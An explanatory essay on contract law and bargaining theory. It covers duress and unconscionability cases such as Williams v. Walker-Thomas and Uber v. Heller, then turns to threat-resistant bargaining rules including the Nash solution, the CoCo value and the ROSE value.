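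Natural emergencies need different treatment, because the victim wants help and somebody has to be willing to provide it. In *Magnolia Petroleum v. National Oil Transport* (1923), a towboat operator found a helpless barge and demanded $15,000 for about a day's tow. The usual rate was $500 to $600 a day, and the court reduced the price to $1,700. If it had cancelled the contract and allowed no payment, the next operator might not have stopped to help. If it had enforced the full $15,000, barge owners might have spent too much on precautions such as spare engines.

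Shavell uses the victim's need as evidence of whether a price is excessive. If a tug charges $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $500, and the ship was in no danger, the owner could have looked for a cheaper tug, so the job was probably difficult. If the ship was sinking, the price probably reflects desperation. Shavell therefore rejects Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's advice that courts should not ask whether the buyer was coerced. He also thinks their case for enforcement assumes that a court must either accept a renegotiated price or cancel the change completely. A court that cancels only excessive prices can protect the buyer without driving the seller away.

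### Where the tests disagree

All four tests support Galtaco, as long as the price increase was no more than it needed to stay open. Its threat was credible and not contrived, it would have gained by closing a business that was losing money, and it had not deliberately created its customer's need. Shavell criticises the court for ignoring the effect of its ruling on future suppliers in Galtaco's position.

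In *Austin v. Loral*, the credibility test gives a different result from the other tests. Austin actually stopped delivering gears to Loral, which suggests that its threat was real. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar say that if the threat was real, the New York court's decision to give Loral its money back leaves similar buyers worse off. Elhauge thinks the threat was contrived. Austin said that rising costs had made the gears unprofitable, but a company that loses money on gears does not usually insist on selling more of them, and future costs cannot explain a higher price for parts it had already delivered. Bayern reports that Seidenfeld and Mungan also agree with the court. Shavell's reasoning supports the court too, since Austin used the threat mainly to exploit Loral's deadline.

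Elhauge has the better argument about Austin if other suppliers pay attention to the ruling. A supplier who knows it will have to return the money has no reason to stop its deliveries. But a supplier who doesn't know the law, or who expects the buyer not to sue, may still make the threat and carry it out, and then the buyer would have been better off with a binding deal. Bayern makes the same point about a homeowner who is about to plant trees. If the homeowner has never heard of the rule, the neighbour loses the chance to pay him not to plant them.

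The rent-seeking test can give a different result from Elhauge's and Shavell's, as a variation on *Austin* shows. Suppose the second order would have let Austin buy faster machinery and make every part more cheaply. Bayern says that Seidenfeld and Mungan would find no duress, because the demand would have created some new value. The threat would still fail Elhauge's test, since Austin would have kept delivering the first order if it couldn't have made the threat. Shavell would probably condemn it too, because Austin created Loral's emergency by stopping deliveries. Bayern agrees with Elhauge and Shavell, arguing that a small gain in efficiency should not excuse a demand whose main purpose is to take money from someone else.

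The rent-seeking test and Shavell's test also differ on emergencies that nobody caused. Seidenfeld and Mungan would uphold a sale of water at an extreme price after a hurricane, because the seller only threatened not to sell. Shavell would have a court refuse to enforce an excessive price. Bayern argues that someone who happens upon a stranded traveller has made no investment that a huge reward could encourage. Professional rescuers do invest, and Shavell would let them charge more than the cost of the rescue itself so that they keep boats ready and search for ships in trouble.

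Shavell's rule requires judges to know roughly what a fair price would be. If they set the limit below the cost of a dangerous rescue, nobody will attempt it, so he advises them to be generous and to intervene only when the price is far out of line. In *The Elfrida* (1898), a ship had run aground but was in no immediate danger, and her owners considered several bids before agreeing to pay $22,000, about a quarter of her value, if the salvors refloated her. The court enforced the full price. Those owners could compare competing bids, and the judges in *Magnolia* could compare the price with the ordinary towing rate.

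## When courts strike down a grossly one-sided bargain

In *Magnolia*, the court cut the towboat operator's price even though the operator had not caused the barge's trouble and had threatened only to leave. Duress cannot explain that result, because it requires an improper threat. Unconscionability requires only that one party be in a weak position and that the terms grossly favour the other.

Unfair terms matter more in unconscionability than in duress. A car dealer who gives a refund because someone threatens to break his windows can cancel it even though the refund is fair, but a person who signs a fair contract from a weak position usually has no claim.

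The idea is old. English courts of equity, which could depart from strict legal rules on grounds of conscience, protected young heirs who sold their inheritances cheaply and people the judges described as poor and ignorant. In 1751 Lord Hardwicke said that a bargain could by itself prove fraud if it was "such as no man in his senses and not under delusion would make". The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Hume v. United States* (1889), when it refused to make the government pay $1,200 a ton for a material worth $35 a ton.

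### A statute without a definition

American judges long preferred to strike down grossly one-sided bargains indirectly. A judge who disliked a clause might read its wording perversely or decide that nobody had properly accepted it. Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, wanted judges to act openly. Section 2-302 of the Code, a model commercial statute that the states have adopted with variations, gives them the power to do so.

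New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Unconscionable Contract or Clause* (2014), applies when a judge finds that a contract or clause was unconscionable "at the time it was made". The judge can then refuse to enforce the contract, enforce it without the offending clause, or limit the clause so that it does no harm. Both sides first get a chance to present evidence.

The section never defines "unconscionable". The Code's official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with the District of Columbia's version, gives as its basic test whether the clauses are "so one-sided as to be unconscionable", which is circular. According to the comment, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to reallocate risks because one side had more bargaining power. Its examples are modest. In one, a ketchup contract gave the buyer limited time to complain, and the court would not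 apply the limit to defects that only a microscope could reveal.

The words "at the time it was made" rule out claims based on later bad luck. In *Campbell Soup v. Wentz* (1948), which the comment cites, two farmers had promised their carrots to Campbell for $23 to $30 a ton, and by delivery the market price was $90. The rise in price would not make such a contract unconscionable. The court objected to other terms, including one that let Campbell reject the carrots in some circumstances and still forbid the farmers to sell them elsewhere.

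If a judge merely deletes an abusive clause, a company risks little by including it, since most customers never sue. Some courts therefore throw out an entire arbitration agreement (a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court) when part of it is abusive. Most American courts also allow unconscionability only as a "shield, not a sword". A customer can use it to resist paying but usually can't use it to recover what she has already paid, whereas Loral got its money back by proving duress. *Unconscionability as a Sword*, a note in the *California Law Review*, criticises this rule.

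### Ora Lee Williams's stereo

The best-known American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Between 1957 and 1962, Williams bought household goods on credit from a shop in Washington while raising seven children on $218 a month from the government. The shop knew this, because the back of her last contract listed her income and her social worker's name. In April 1962, when she owed $164, it sold her a stereo for $514.95. She soon missed a payment.

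The printed contract spread every payment across all the customer's purchases in proportion to what she still owed on each. Suppose she owes $20 on a lamp and $180 on a newer bed, and pays $20. If the money went to the older debt, the lamp would be hers. Under the clause, $2 goes to the lamp and $18 to the bed, and the shop can still take back both. Nothing belonged to her until she had paid for everything, and each new purchase delayed that. Williams had paid about $1,400 of a total of $1,800. According to *The Other Walker Thomas* (Farr 2023), a US marshal seized everything she had bought from the shop.

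The local appeals court condemned the shop's conduct but thought it had no power to help, and suggested that Congress pass a law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, disagreed that courts lacked this power. Judge Skelly Wright noted that Congress had since enacted section 2-302 for the District. The section did not govern Williams's contract, but he took it as good evidence of what the common law should be.

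Wright defined unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other. A gross inequality of bargaining power can remove meaningful choice, and so can fine print or deceptive selling, especially when the buyer has little education. People who sign without reading normally take the risk that the terms are bad, but Wright thought that a buyer with little power and little knowledge of commercially unreasonable terms had probably never consented to all of them.

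Judge Wright did not decide whether Williams's contract was unconscionable. The lower courts had made no findings on the point, so he sent the case back to the trial court. Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams had known exactly where she stood, and he worried about other customers, writing that many people on welfare need credit and that some shops will take the risk of selling to them only if the shops' pricing gives some protection.

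In *The Rise and Fall of Unconscionability as the 'Law of the Poor'*, Fleming describes how the litigation drew public attention to the problem and the District's lawmakers eventually banned the clause. A ban protects every customer, including those who would never have hired a lawyer.

### Unfair process and unfair terms

In *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), the law professor Arthur Leff named two kinds of unconscionability that judges still distinguish. He used "procedural unconscionability" for "bargaining naughtiness", such as hidden clauses and high-pressure selling, and "substantive unconscionability" for harshness in the terms themselves. Most American courts require some of each to strike down a bargain.

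Courts differ on how much unfairness they require in the bargaining process and in the terms before they strike down a contract. Some set a separate minimum for each. A growing majority use a sliding scale, on which more of one makes up for less of the other. Judges don't assign scores, but suppose a court rated the unfairness of process and terms out of ten. If it required at least five for each, it would uphold a contract that scored two for process and nine for terms. If it used a sliding scale that required a total of ten and at least one point for each, it would strike down the same contract.

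*Sliding Scales of Justice*, another note in the *California Law Review*, traces how this worked in California, which decides far more of these cases than other states. In *Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991), a desperate borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere had agreed to pay 200% interest on $99,000, about ten times the usual rate. The process was only slightly unfair, but the rate was so harsh that the court refused to enforce it. In *OTO v. Kho* (2019), the California Supreme Court used the scale in the other direction. An employer had told a worker to sign a dense arbitration agreement on the spot, and any time he spent reading it reduced his pay. The arbitration procedure might have been acceptable if he had knowingly agreed to it, but the court struck down the agreement mainly because of how the employer had got his signature.

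Justice Chin, dissenting in *Kho*, thought the majority had distorted the doctrine, which traditionally concerned terms that shock the conscience. The *California Law Review* note approves of the decision and would sometimes let either kind of unfairness suffice alone. It also gives a good argument for *Carboni*, which is that people rarely accept ruinous terms when they understand them and have alternatives, so such terms are evidence of a bad process. The argument is weaker in reverse because a bad process is poor evidence of bad terms, so *Kho* has to rest on the idea that people are entitled to understand what they give up.

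### A US$14,500 fee to complain

In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada went further than most American courts have. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app and earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars for a 40-to-50-hour week. To get the work, he clicked to accept a standard contract that he could not negotiate. The contract sent any dispute to mediation and then arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration and Dutch law governing.

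Starting that process cost US$14,500 in fees, close to his annual income, not counting lawyers or travel. The contract did not mention the fees, and Uber had not attached the rules that imposed them. In 2017 Heller began a class action, claiming that drivers were employees with rights under Ontario law. Uber asked the court to halt the case and leave the matter to an arbitrator.

Canadian courts normally let the arbitrator decide first whether an arbitration clause is valid. Here Heller would have had to pay the fee to argue that it was invalid, so the judges decided the question themselves. Justices Abella and Rowe wrote for seven of the nine judges. Under their test, a contract is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power produced an improvident bargain.

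Inequality of bargaining power means that one party could not adequately protect its own interests when making the contract. The majority gave two common examples, necessity and what it called "cognitive asymmetry". In necessity cases, the weaker party depends so heavily on the other that it would accept almost anything. The classic example is a captain stranded at sea, but financial desperation can also qualify, even without duress. In cases of cognitive asymmetry, only one party could really understand the terms.

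A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one, judged at the time of contracting. The majority recognized that this test needs care when someone is desperate, because almost any agreement will improve that person's position. A drowning man gains from a rescue even if it costs him his life savings. In such cases, judges should look at whether the stronger party has gained too much, for instance by charging far above the market price. Both sides can prefer a coerced or desperate bargain to no bargain, so the weaker party's preference for the deal doesn't settle whether it was fair.

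Uber had proposed a stricter test that required a grossly unfair transaction, no suitable advice, an overwhelming imbalance of power, and proof that the stronger party knowingly took advantage. The majority rejected all four as fixed requirements. Advice may help a person understand a contract, for example, but it will not make them less desperate. Knowing exploitation can be good evidence of unequal power, but a weaker party "is as disadvantaged by inadvertent exploitation as by deliberate exploitation". If the test required knowledge, companies could also avoid the doctrine by using mass contracts in which they never deal with the customer.

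Heller met both parts of the test. He had no say in the terms and no reason to suspect what they would cost him, and the clause made all his other rights under the contract unenforceable in practice.

Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but thought the majority's test had no real limits, because almost every contract involves some difference in bargaining power. The old cases concerned people with a particular vulnerability, such as the stranded captain or an elderly person with dementia, whereas Heller's only complaint about the process was that he had signed a standard form. If that is enough, Brown reasoned, a judge can review the terms of every standard contract in the country. He also thought the stronger party must at least have had reason to know of the weakness, since otherwise it cannot tell whether its deal is binding. He objected, too, that the word "unduly" in the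 majority's test leaves judges to apply their own sense of fairness.

He would have applied an older rule, that a contract cannot deny someone access to justice. He pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, Uber could have saved the clause by stating the fee openly, even though drivers still could not have paid it.

The majority in *Heller* said that a standard form does not by itself prove unequal bargaining power, but Girgis (2020), in *The Expansion of Unconscionability*, argues that the judgment never explains what more a claimant needs. She thinks legislatures should regulate standard contracts, because they can write a whole scheme and companies can plan around it. She is also unsure that Heller's bargain was so bad, since he had used Uber's free complaints service over 300 times and usually got an answer within 48 hours. *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, a comment in the *Harvard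 Law Review*, criticizes the judges for relying too casually on American law. Few American courts would condemn the process behind a contract only because it was a standard form.

Brown's rule fits Heller's case better, because the clause harmed drivers whether or not they were informed. Brown's complaint about vagueness is less convincing when the weaker party is desperate. A stranded captain is vulnerable in the way Brown requires, and the judge can compare the agreed price with the ordinary price of a tow.

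### England's narrower rule

England has no general rule against exploiting unequal bargaining power. Lord Denning proposed one in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), in which an elderly farmer had mortgaged his home to the bank to support his son's failing business. Denning thought the rules on duress, rescue at sea and the exploitation of poor people were examples of a single principle. The other two judges released the farmer on the narrower ground that the bank had abused his trust. In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), Lord Scarman doubted that the law needed Denning's principle, since Parliament had taken on the protection of weaker parties. The judges in *Times Travel* did not adopt a general principle either.

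An English court can still cancel an unconscionable bargain, but the claimant normally has to show a serious disadvantage, very bad terms, and morally culpable exploitation by the other side. In *Alec Lobb v Total Oil* (1985), a struggling garage company leased its site to its petrol supplier and took it back on terms that tied the garage to that supplier's petrol for 21 years. Its owners had gone ahead against their solicitors' advice, and the court upheld the deal. One judge said that courts should step in only in exceptional cases, where it was not right to let the strong "push the weak to the wall". The Canadian majority quoted that phrase to support a much wider rule.

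English consumers can instead rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under the Act, unfair terms do not bind a consumer, but courts generally cannot use it to review a price that the trader stated clearly.

### How often claims succeed

In 1982 and 1983, American courts decided 54 claims of unconscionability and accepted nine, about 17%. In 2002 and 2003 they decided 235 and accepted 100, or 42.5%. Arbitration agreements account for much of the change. Eight of the earlier cases and 161 of the later ones concerned them. In the later period courts struck down 50.3% of these agreements, against 25.6% of other contracts. A federal statute forbids states to make special rules against arbitration but lets judges apply general contract defences, so a judge who distrusts arbitration has a reason to rely on unconscionability. Companies may also have been writing harsher clauses.

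The national figures do not show the differences between state courts, which Landrum (2014) found to be wide in *Much Ado About Nothing*, a study of 460 cases from 20 states between 1980 and 2012. In many of those states, the cases did not support the claim that courts are hostile to arbitration.

In *Demystifying Unconscionability*, McCall (2020) coded 463 federal and state cases from 2013 to 2017 and concluded that results are very predictable and that judges in practice use something simpler than the two-part test. Predictability only partly answers the complaint that the doctrine is arbitrary, because if a state's courts rejected nearly every claim, anyone could predict the results there without understanding the law.

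These studies also miss most of the relevant contracts, because few people sue over a bad contract and a company with an indefensible clause can settle before a judge rules on it. A success rate therefore shows how judges treat the claims that reach them, but gives little indication of how many grossly unfair bargains go unchallenged.

Russell reports in the *UC Davis Law Review* that courts "from New Mexico to Delaware" have questioned, and often invalidated, payday loans, mortgages, medical bills and bank charges, although treatises often say that a high price alone is not enough for unconscionability. So some judges review the central exchange as well as the small print.

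### What could justify the refusal

Leff thought section 2-302 gave judges an emotionally satisfying word and nothing to apply. He most sharply criticised the official comment, which condemns oppression but tells judges to leave alone the results of superior bargaining power. If power doesn't make a bargain oppressive, it is hard to see what does. Schmitz, in *Embracing Unconscionability's Safety Net Function*, answers that the doctrine has to be flexible because it exists to catch unfairness that more precise rules miss. This is a fair defence of a vague standard, but it leaves open what counts as unfair.

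In *Unconscionability* (1975), the law professor Richard Epstein argued for a narrower use of the doctrine. Fraud, duress and incapacity already release people from contracts, but they are hard to prove, especially when the debt is small. Epstein would let courts refuse to enforce types of bargain in which such abuses are common, without proof in each case. He would not let judges reject terms because they look harsh, since judges often misunderstand what the terms are for. He defended the clause in *Williams* because furniture loses resale value quickly, so a shop that can recover only the last item may lose money on a default. If the shop can also take earlier purchases, it can lend without demanding a large deposit.

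That explains why a shop would want the clause, but second-hand household goods sell for little, and a family that loses its beds has to replace them. So much of the clause's value to the shop may come from the customer's fear of seizure.

Epstein's approach also assumes that people can recognise an acceptable process. In *Contract Law and Distributive Justice* (1980), Anthony Kronman argued that this is the hard part. Every bargainer uses some advantage over the other, such as strength, money, skill or knowledge. The law forbids a robber to use his strength and a swindler to use his cunning, but it often lets an expert profit from what he knows. Calling only the expert's deals voluntary restates this distinction without justifying it. Kronman would allow a type of advantage-taking only if the people it is used against are better off in the long run than they would be if the law forbade it.

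A geologist might buy land cheaply because she knows it contains copper. If the law made her share what she knew, fewer people would search for copper, and landowners as a group might end up poorer. This argument does not justify lying about the copper. Under Kronman's rule, Danaher's worry about credit becomes central to *Williams*. If shops would stop lending to poor customers without the clause, and those customers would be worse off as a result, courts should enforce the clause.

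Kronman's rule therefore has the same problem as any duress rule meant to help the victim, since refusing to enforce a bargain can leave weaker parties with nothing. The rule also does not depend on how the gains are divided. Suppose a loan would produce a benefit of 100, and a lender will make it only on terms that give him 95 and the borrower 5. Kronman would have courts enforce such loans, because if they refused, lenders would stop lending and borrowers would get nothing instead of 5.

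Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor, gives a different reason for refusing to enforce such bargains in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). She was answering the charge that unconscionability is paternalistic, meaning that judges override a person's decision because they think they know her interests better. Shiffrin replies that a court may be concerned with its own conduct and decline to help one person exploit another, just as a private person may. The borrower remains free to pay, and the judge need not think that she chose badly. But a lender who sues her is asking public officials to take her money for him, by force if necessary, just as Walker-Thomas needed the marshal to take back Williams's furniture.

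Shiffrin's reason still applies in the example of the loan, even though every argument from the borrower's interests now favours enforcement, because 5 is better than nothing. The reason depends on whether the lender is exploiting her and wants the court's help to do it, and both remain true when refusal means she doesn't get the loan. Similarly, someone with a van can refuse to help a landlord carry out a cruel eviction, and his reason doesn't disappear if the tenant would rather get it over with. Anyone whom the stronger party asks for help in collecting can have the same reason, which matters for bargains between parties with no judge above them.

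Shiffrin's reason for refusing to enforce the loan is still not decisive. Refusal keeps judges from taking part in exploitation, but it hurts borrowers who wanted the money, and if they are very poor, that harm may outweigh the benefit. The court can sometimes avoid the harm by limiting the terms instead of cancelling the contract. If the lender would still lend for a share of 60, a court that enforces only 60 leaves the borrower with 40. Shiffrin's reason also does not answer Leff, because it still needs a standard for exploitation, and a judge who cannot explain why a share of 95 is exploitative is only expressing distaste.

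*Campbell Soup v. Wentz* is a nearly pure example of her reason. The judges did not want to reward the farmers, who had deliberately broken their contract and sold carrots to someone else, and they left Campbell free to sue for damages. They refused only to order the farmers to hand over the carrots. They said Campbell had driven "too hard a bargain for a court of conscience to assist".

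## Bargaining rules that give no reward for threats

Campbell needed a court order to get its carrots, so the judges could protect the farmers by refusing to give one. Two parties with no judge above them can protect themselves only by how they bargain. A party that accepts any offer better than the alternative encourages others to make the alternative worse. Bargaining theorists, mostly economists and mathematicians, have looked for rules that divide the gains from an agreement without rewarding this tactic.

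### The disagreement point

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem as a set of outcomes that two parties could reach together, plus a disagreement point, which plays the role that the baseline plays in theories of coercion. Let u1 and u2 be the two parties' payoffs from a deal, and t1 and t2 their payoffs without one. Nash's solution is the deal, among those at least as good as disagreement for both, with the largest value of

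(u1 − t1)(u2 − t2)

Suppose Carla and Dev are dividing $100. If neither would have anything without a deal, the product of their gains from the deal is largest when each gets $50. If Carla would have $30 without a deal and Dev would have $10, the product is largest when Carla gets $60 and Dev gets $40. Each then gets their fallback plus half of the remaining $60.

Nash's rule does not require a common scale of utility, unlike the weighted sum in a value handshake. Multiplying all of Carla's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product.

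But the rule takes the disagreement point as given. If Carla finds a way to make a breakdown cost Dev $40, his fallback drops from $10 to −$30, and the split moves to 80–20. There is still only $100 to share, and Carla gains 50 cents for every dollar she takes off Dev's fallback. Ehud Kalai proposed a different rule, which chooses the deal that maximises the smaller of the two gains. That rule also measures gains from the disagreement point, so Carla's threat would raise her share under it too.

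### Choosing a threat

In 1953 Nash made the disagreement point part of the game. Each party first says what it would do if the talks failed, and the parties then apply his bargaining rule, using the outcome of those actions as the disagreement point. Each therefore picks the fallback that will win it the best deal, even one it would hate to carry out.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate this kind of bargaining with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Call them Ada and Ben. Each day 200 customers go to the beach and 80 to the airport. Ada makes $3 per customer and Ben makes $1, and if they choose the same place they share its customers equally. Their daily profits in dollars are:

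| | Ben at the airport | Ben at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Ada at the airport | Ada 120, Ben 40 | Ada 240, Ben 200 |
| Ada at the beach | Ada 600, Ben 80 | Ada 300, Ben 100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $400 between them. They would make $680 if Ben went to the airport, but he would need a payment to go there.

To work out the payment, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the vendors want the same thing, the largest possible total. In the competitive part, each wants to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The result is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. If a and b are the two parties' payoffs, and L is the lead that the first party can guarantee when the other is trying to shrink it, then

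first party's value = ½ · max(a + b) + ½ · L

second party's value = ½ · max(a + b) − ½ · L

The largest total is $680. Ada can guarantee a lead of $200 by going to the beach, and Ben's best response is to go there too. She therefore gets $340 + $100 = $440, and Ben gets $340 − $100 = $240. To reach this split, Ada works the beach, earns $600 and pays Ben $160 to work the airport.

The CoCo value has a strong claim to be the natural answer for two parties who can make binding agreements, can pay each other, and value each extra dollar equally. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, report that in this setting it coincides with all the major solutions in which the parties choose their threats, including those of Nash and the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It is also the only solution that meets five conditions:

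- The parties leave no money on the table.
- A party that does better than the other in every possible outcome also gets the larger value.
- If someone hands a party a fixed sum before the game, its value rises by that sum.
- Adding an option that merely mixes existing options at random changes nothing.
- Gaining a new option never lowers a party's value.

### The price of a nasty option

A problem arises when the new option is a way to hurt someone. Suppose Ben buys a smoke machine that would drive away $200 of Ada's trade wherever she stood and would cost him $10 to run. Ada's guaranteed lead falls by $190, from $200 to $10. Ben's share rises from $240 to $335 and hers falls to $345, even if he never switches the machine on. If it could do $2,000 of damage, he would get $1,235 and Ada would lose $555.

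*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor on the online forum LessWrong, makes this criticism. If one player gains an option that costs him nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles him to $500 for not using it. The formula gives this figure because the best total is zero, reached when nobody uses the option, and the lead is $1,000. Everyone who bargains by this rule therefore has a reason to keep inventing worse things to do to other people.

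Threats matter just as much in the version for larger groups. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman say that a group has an effective threat if, by acting together against everyone else, it can guarantee itself a higher total than the rest get. Their first axiom is that every player receives the same amount when no group has an effective threat, so whenever shares are unequal, some group must have one.

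The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He was criticising an analysis by R. B. Braithwaite in which Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, have to share out evenings for playing. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither, but Luke prefers silence to the noise. Matthew can therefore tolerate a breakdown better, and Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls observed that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist who played sonatas, the same reasoning would let Matthew drum as often as he liked. Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point, and Rawls did not think bargaining theory could supply one.

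An old reply, in a tradition that runs from Hobbes to the twentieth-century philosopher David Gauthier, is that if morality is an arrangement that benefits everyone who joins it, its terms have to reflect bargaining power, because otherwise the strong would do better outside it. This resembles Tomasik's argument for power weights. It explains why Ada will not accept less than she could earn without Ben, but not why Ben should earn more because he owns a smoke machine that he would never have a reason to use if Ada couldn't pay him.

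### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

To stop rewarding such machines, a bargaining rule has to break one of the five conditions for the CoCo value. Diffractor drops the last condition, that a new option never hurts the party who gains it. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver's car has no steering wheel through no fault of his own, any sensible opponent swerves. If someone then fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time, so the new option leaves the driver worse off.

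The argument for the CoCo value depends on overlooking the difference between a player who cannot avoid causing harm and one who can. It starts with a player whose only move is harmful. A sensible opponent would pay him the CoCo value, and since extra options cannot hurt him, he must get at least as much when he has other moves. Diffractor answers that people may be willing to pay a lot when someone cannot avoid harming them, but refuse to pay someone who could easily stop. Courts treat natural emergencies and engineered ones differently for a similar reason.

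Diffractor's first replacement keeps the even split of the gains but requires the disagreement point to be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each party does the best it can for itself given the other's choice. If the talks fail, Ben will go to the beach because that earns him most, and he will leave the smoke machine off because running it costs him $10 and gains him nothing. Ada will go to the beach too. The fallback is $300 for her and $100 for him, and the gains from cooperation are $280, so she gets $440 and he gets $240 whether or not he owns the machine. The rule ignores contrived threats, in Elhauge's sense.

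Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, which let the parties coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. Neither party has a reason to deviate from its role. Computers can find correlated equilibria quickly, but generally not Nash equilibria.

Both versions leave the parties with too many possible fallbacks. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the other swerves, and another with the roles reversed. Each driver prefers the one in which he goes straight, so they must first bargain over which to use as the fallback. With more than two parties, the rule also depends on what each possible alliance could achieve alone. That in turn depends on whether everyone else is cooperating, fighting or forming alliances of their own, and Diffractor found no satisfactory way to settle it.

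A tiny change in payoffs can also change the settlement under this rule by a large amount. Suppose the party who can inflict the $1,000 harm would earn one cent by doing so. Inflicting it is now his best choice if the talks fail, so the fallback includes the full $1,000 loss, and he can collect about $500 to refrain. Without the cent, he would get nothing. A party who slightly enjoyed causing harm could likewise collect a large payment, and a commenter on Diffractor's post noted that parties would have an incentive to change their own preferences before bargaining.

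### Taking turns to go first

The same writer's later proposal, the ROSE value, removes the jump. In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. The payer offers exactly enough to make the best joint outcome as attractive to the other party as what it would have chosen for itself. So the party who would earn a cent by causing the $1,000 harm is paid a cent not to cause it.

ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction. When both parties can act, the rule averages the results of each party moving first, as if a coin toss decided the order.

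If Ada goes first, she commits to the beach. Ben could earn $100 by joining her, so she pays him $20 on top of the $80 he would make in sales at the airport. She keeps $580. If Ben goes first, he commits to the beach. Ada could earn $300 by joining him, but he could pay her $60 on top of the $240 she would earn at the airport, and keep $140. Ada does better by guaranteeing him that $140 if he takes the airport and leaves her the beach. She keeps $540. Averaged over the two orders, Ada gets $560 and Ben gets $120.

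Ben's smoke machine does not help him if it hurts Ada equally wherever she goes, because it reduces what there is to share as well as what she would accept. This resistance to threats is the main attraction of the ROSE value, but a weak party can still end up with very little under it. Ben gets half of what he would get under the CoCo value, because his main contribution is to keep out of Ada's way and she can get him to do that for little in return.

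ROSE doesn't stop every threat. If Ben moves first and commits to running the machine only if Ada comes to the beach, her best choice is to work the airport for $240, and he no longer has to pay her the extra $60. His average share rises from $120 to $150. A machine ten times as powerful would gain him no more than that under ROSE, but it would gain him almost $1,000 under the CoCo value. Under ROSE, the return on a threat depends on what the threatener could get from the victim's compliance, not on how much harm he threatens.

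Diffractor needed two attempts to extend the rule to larger groups. The test case was a shared house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it, with the bomb treated as a player. Under the first version of the rule, the housemates paid the bomb too little, so it exploded. The repaired version averages over every order in which all the players could move, and it gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Where the parties cannot pay each other, a game can have several ROSE outcomes, and they still have to agree on one. Diffractor has proved that the rule is the only one meeting a set of reasonable conditions, but the proof covers just the simple case in which one party acts and the other pays.

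### Opponents who will not back down

An equilibrium fallback assumes that when talks fail, each party does whatever is then best for it. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should instead choose the policy that works out best overall and stick to it, even when a particular step leaves it worse off. A commenter raised this against Diffractor's proposal. If other parties can predict an agent's policy, running the smoke machine whenever talks fail could work out better for the agent than leaving it off. An agent able to commit itself can therefore make almost any fallback its real one, which removes the distinction between sincere and contrived fallbacks.

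The commenter suggested using what really happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements avoid. Elhauge's test for contrived threats has the same problem.

Ben can commit to running the machine whenever Ada refuses, but Ada, the victim, can also commit to always refusing. Each wants the other to adapt. If both commit, the machine runs and both lose, and rational choice theory does not determine which of them should have given way. Some writers expect very capable agents to settle on ignoring threats, partly because potential victims could coordinate on doing so, but other forces favour the threatener.

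Writers on decision theory often illustrate the problem with a rock. One player proposes how to split $10 with a second player, and both get nothing if the second refuses. A rock with "$9" painted on it then replaces the first player. The rock can't negotiate, so a second player who takes the better option accepts $1. Sending the rock wins $9, more than most rational negotiators would get, so everyone has a reason to send one next time.

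Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed that the second player should sometimes refuse an unfair split, just often enough that the first player does not gain by proposing it. If the fair share is $5 and the first player wants $6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5, so he would do better to ask for $5.

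| First player's demand | Second player accepts with probability just under | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

More generally, let F be what the demander would get from a fair deal, D what he would get if his demand succeeded, and R what he gets if the other side refuses. The demand doesn't pay as long as the probability of giving in is below

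(F − R) / (D − R)

Suppose that in a game of Chicken a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the formula gives a break-even swerving probability of 102/105, so the other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave him worse off than if he had cooperated. When a refusal would hurt the demander badly, a small chance of refusal is enough to deter him.

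In the opposite case, carrying out the $1,000 harm costs the threatener nothing. F and R are then both zero, and any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, so the victim can remove the incentive only by never paying. If the threatener carries out the threat anyway, the victim suffers the full $1,000 harm.

Unlike a flat rule against unfair offers, random refusal tolerates honest disagreement. Someone who sincerely thinks 60–40 is fair will still reach a deal five times out of six with someone who thinks 50–50 is. It would be a mistake to apply random refusal to a natural hazard, such as a falling boulder, because the boulder falls whether or not drivers swerve. But someone might roll a boulder because drivers swerve, and a clever threatener will try to seem as unresponsive as a natural hazard. A company does something similar when it sends a complaint to an employee with no authority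 to offer a refund.

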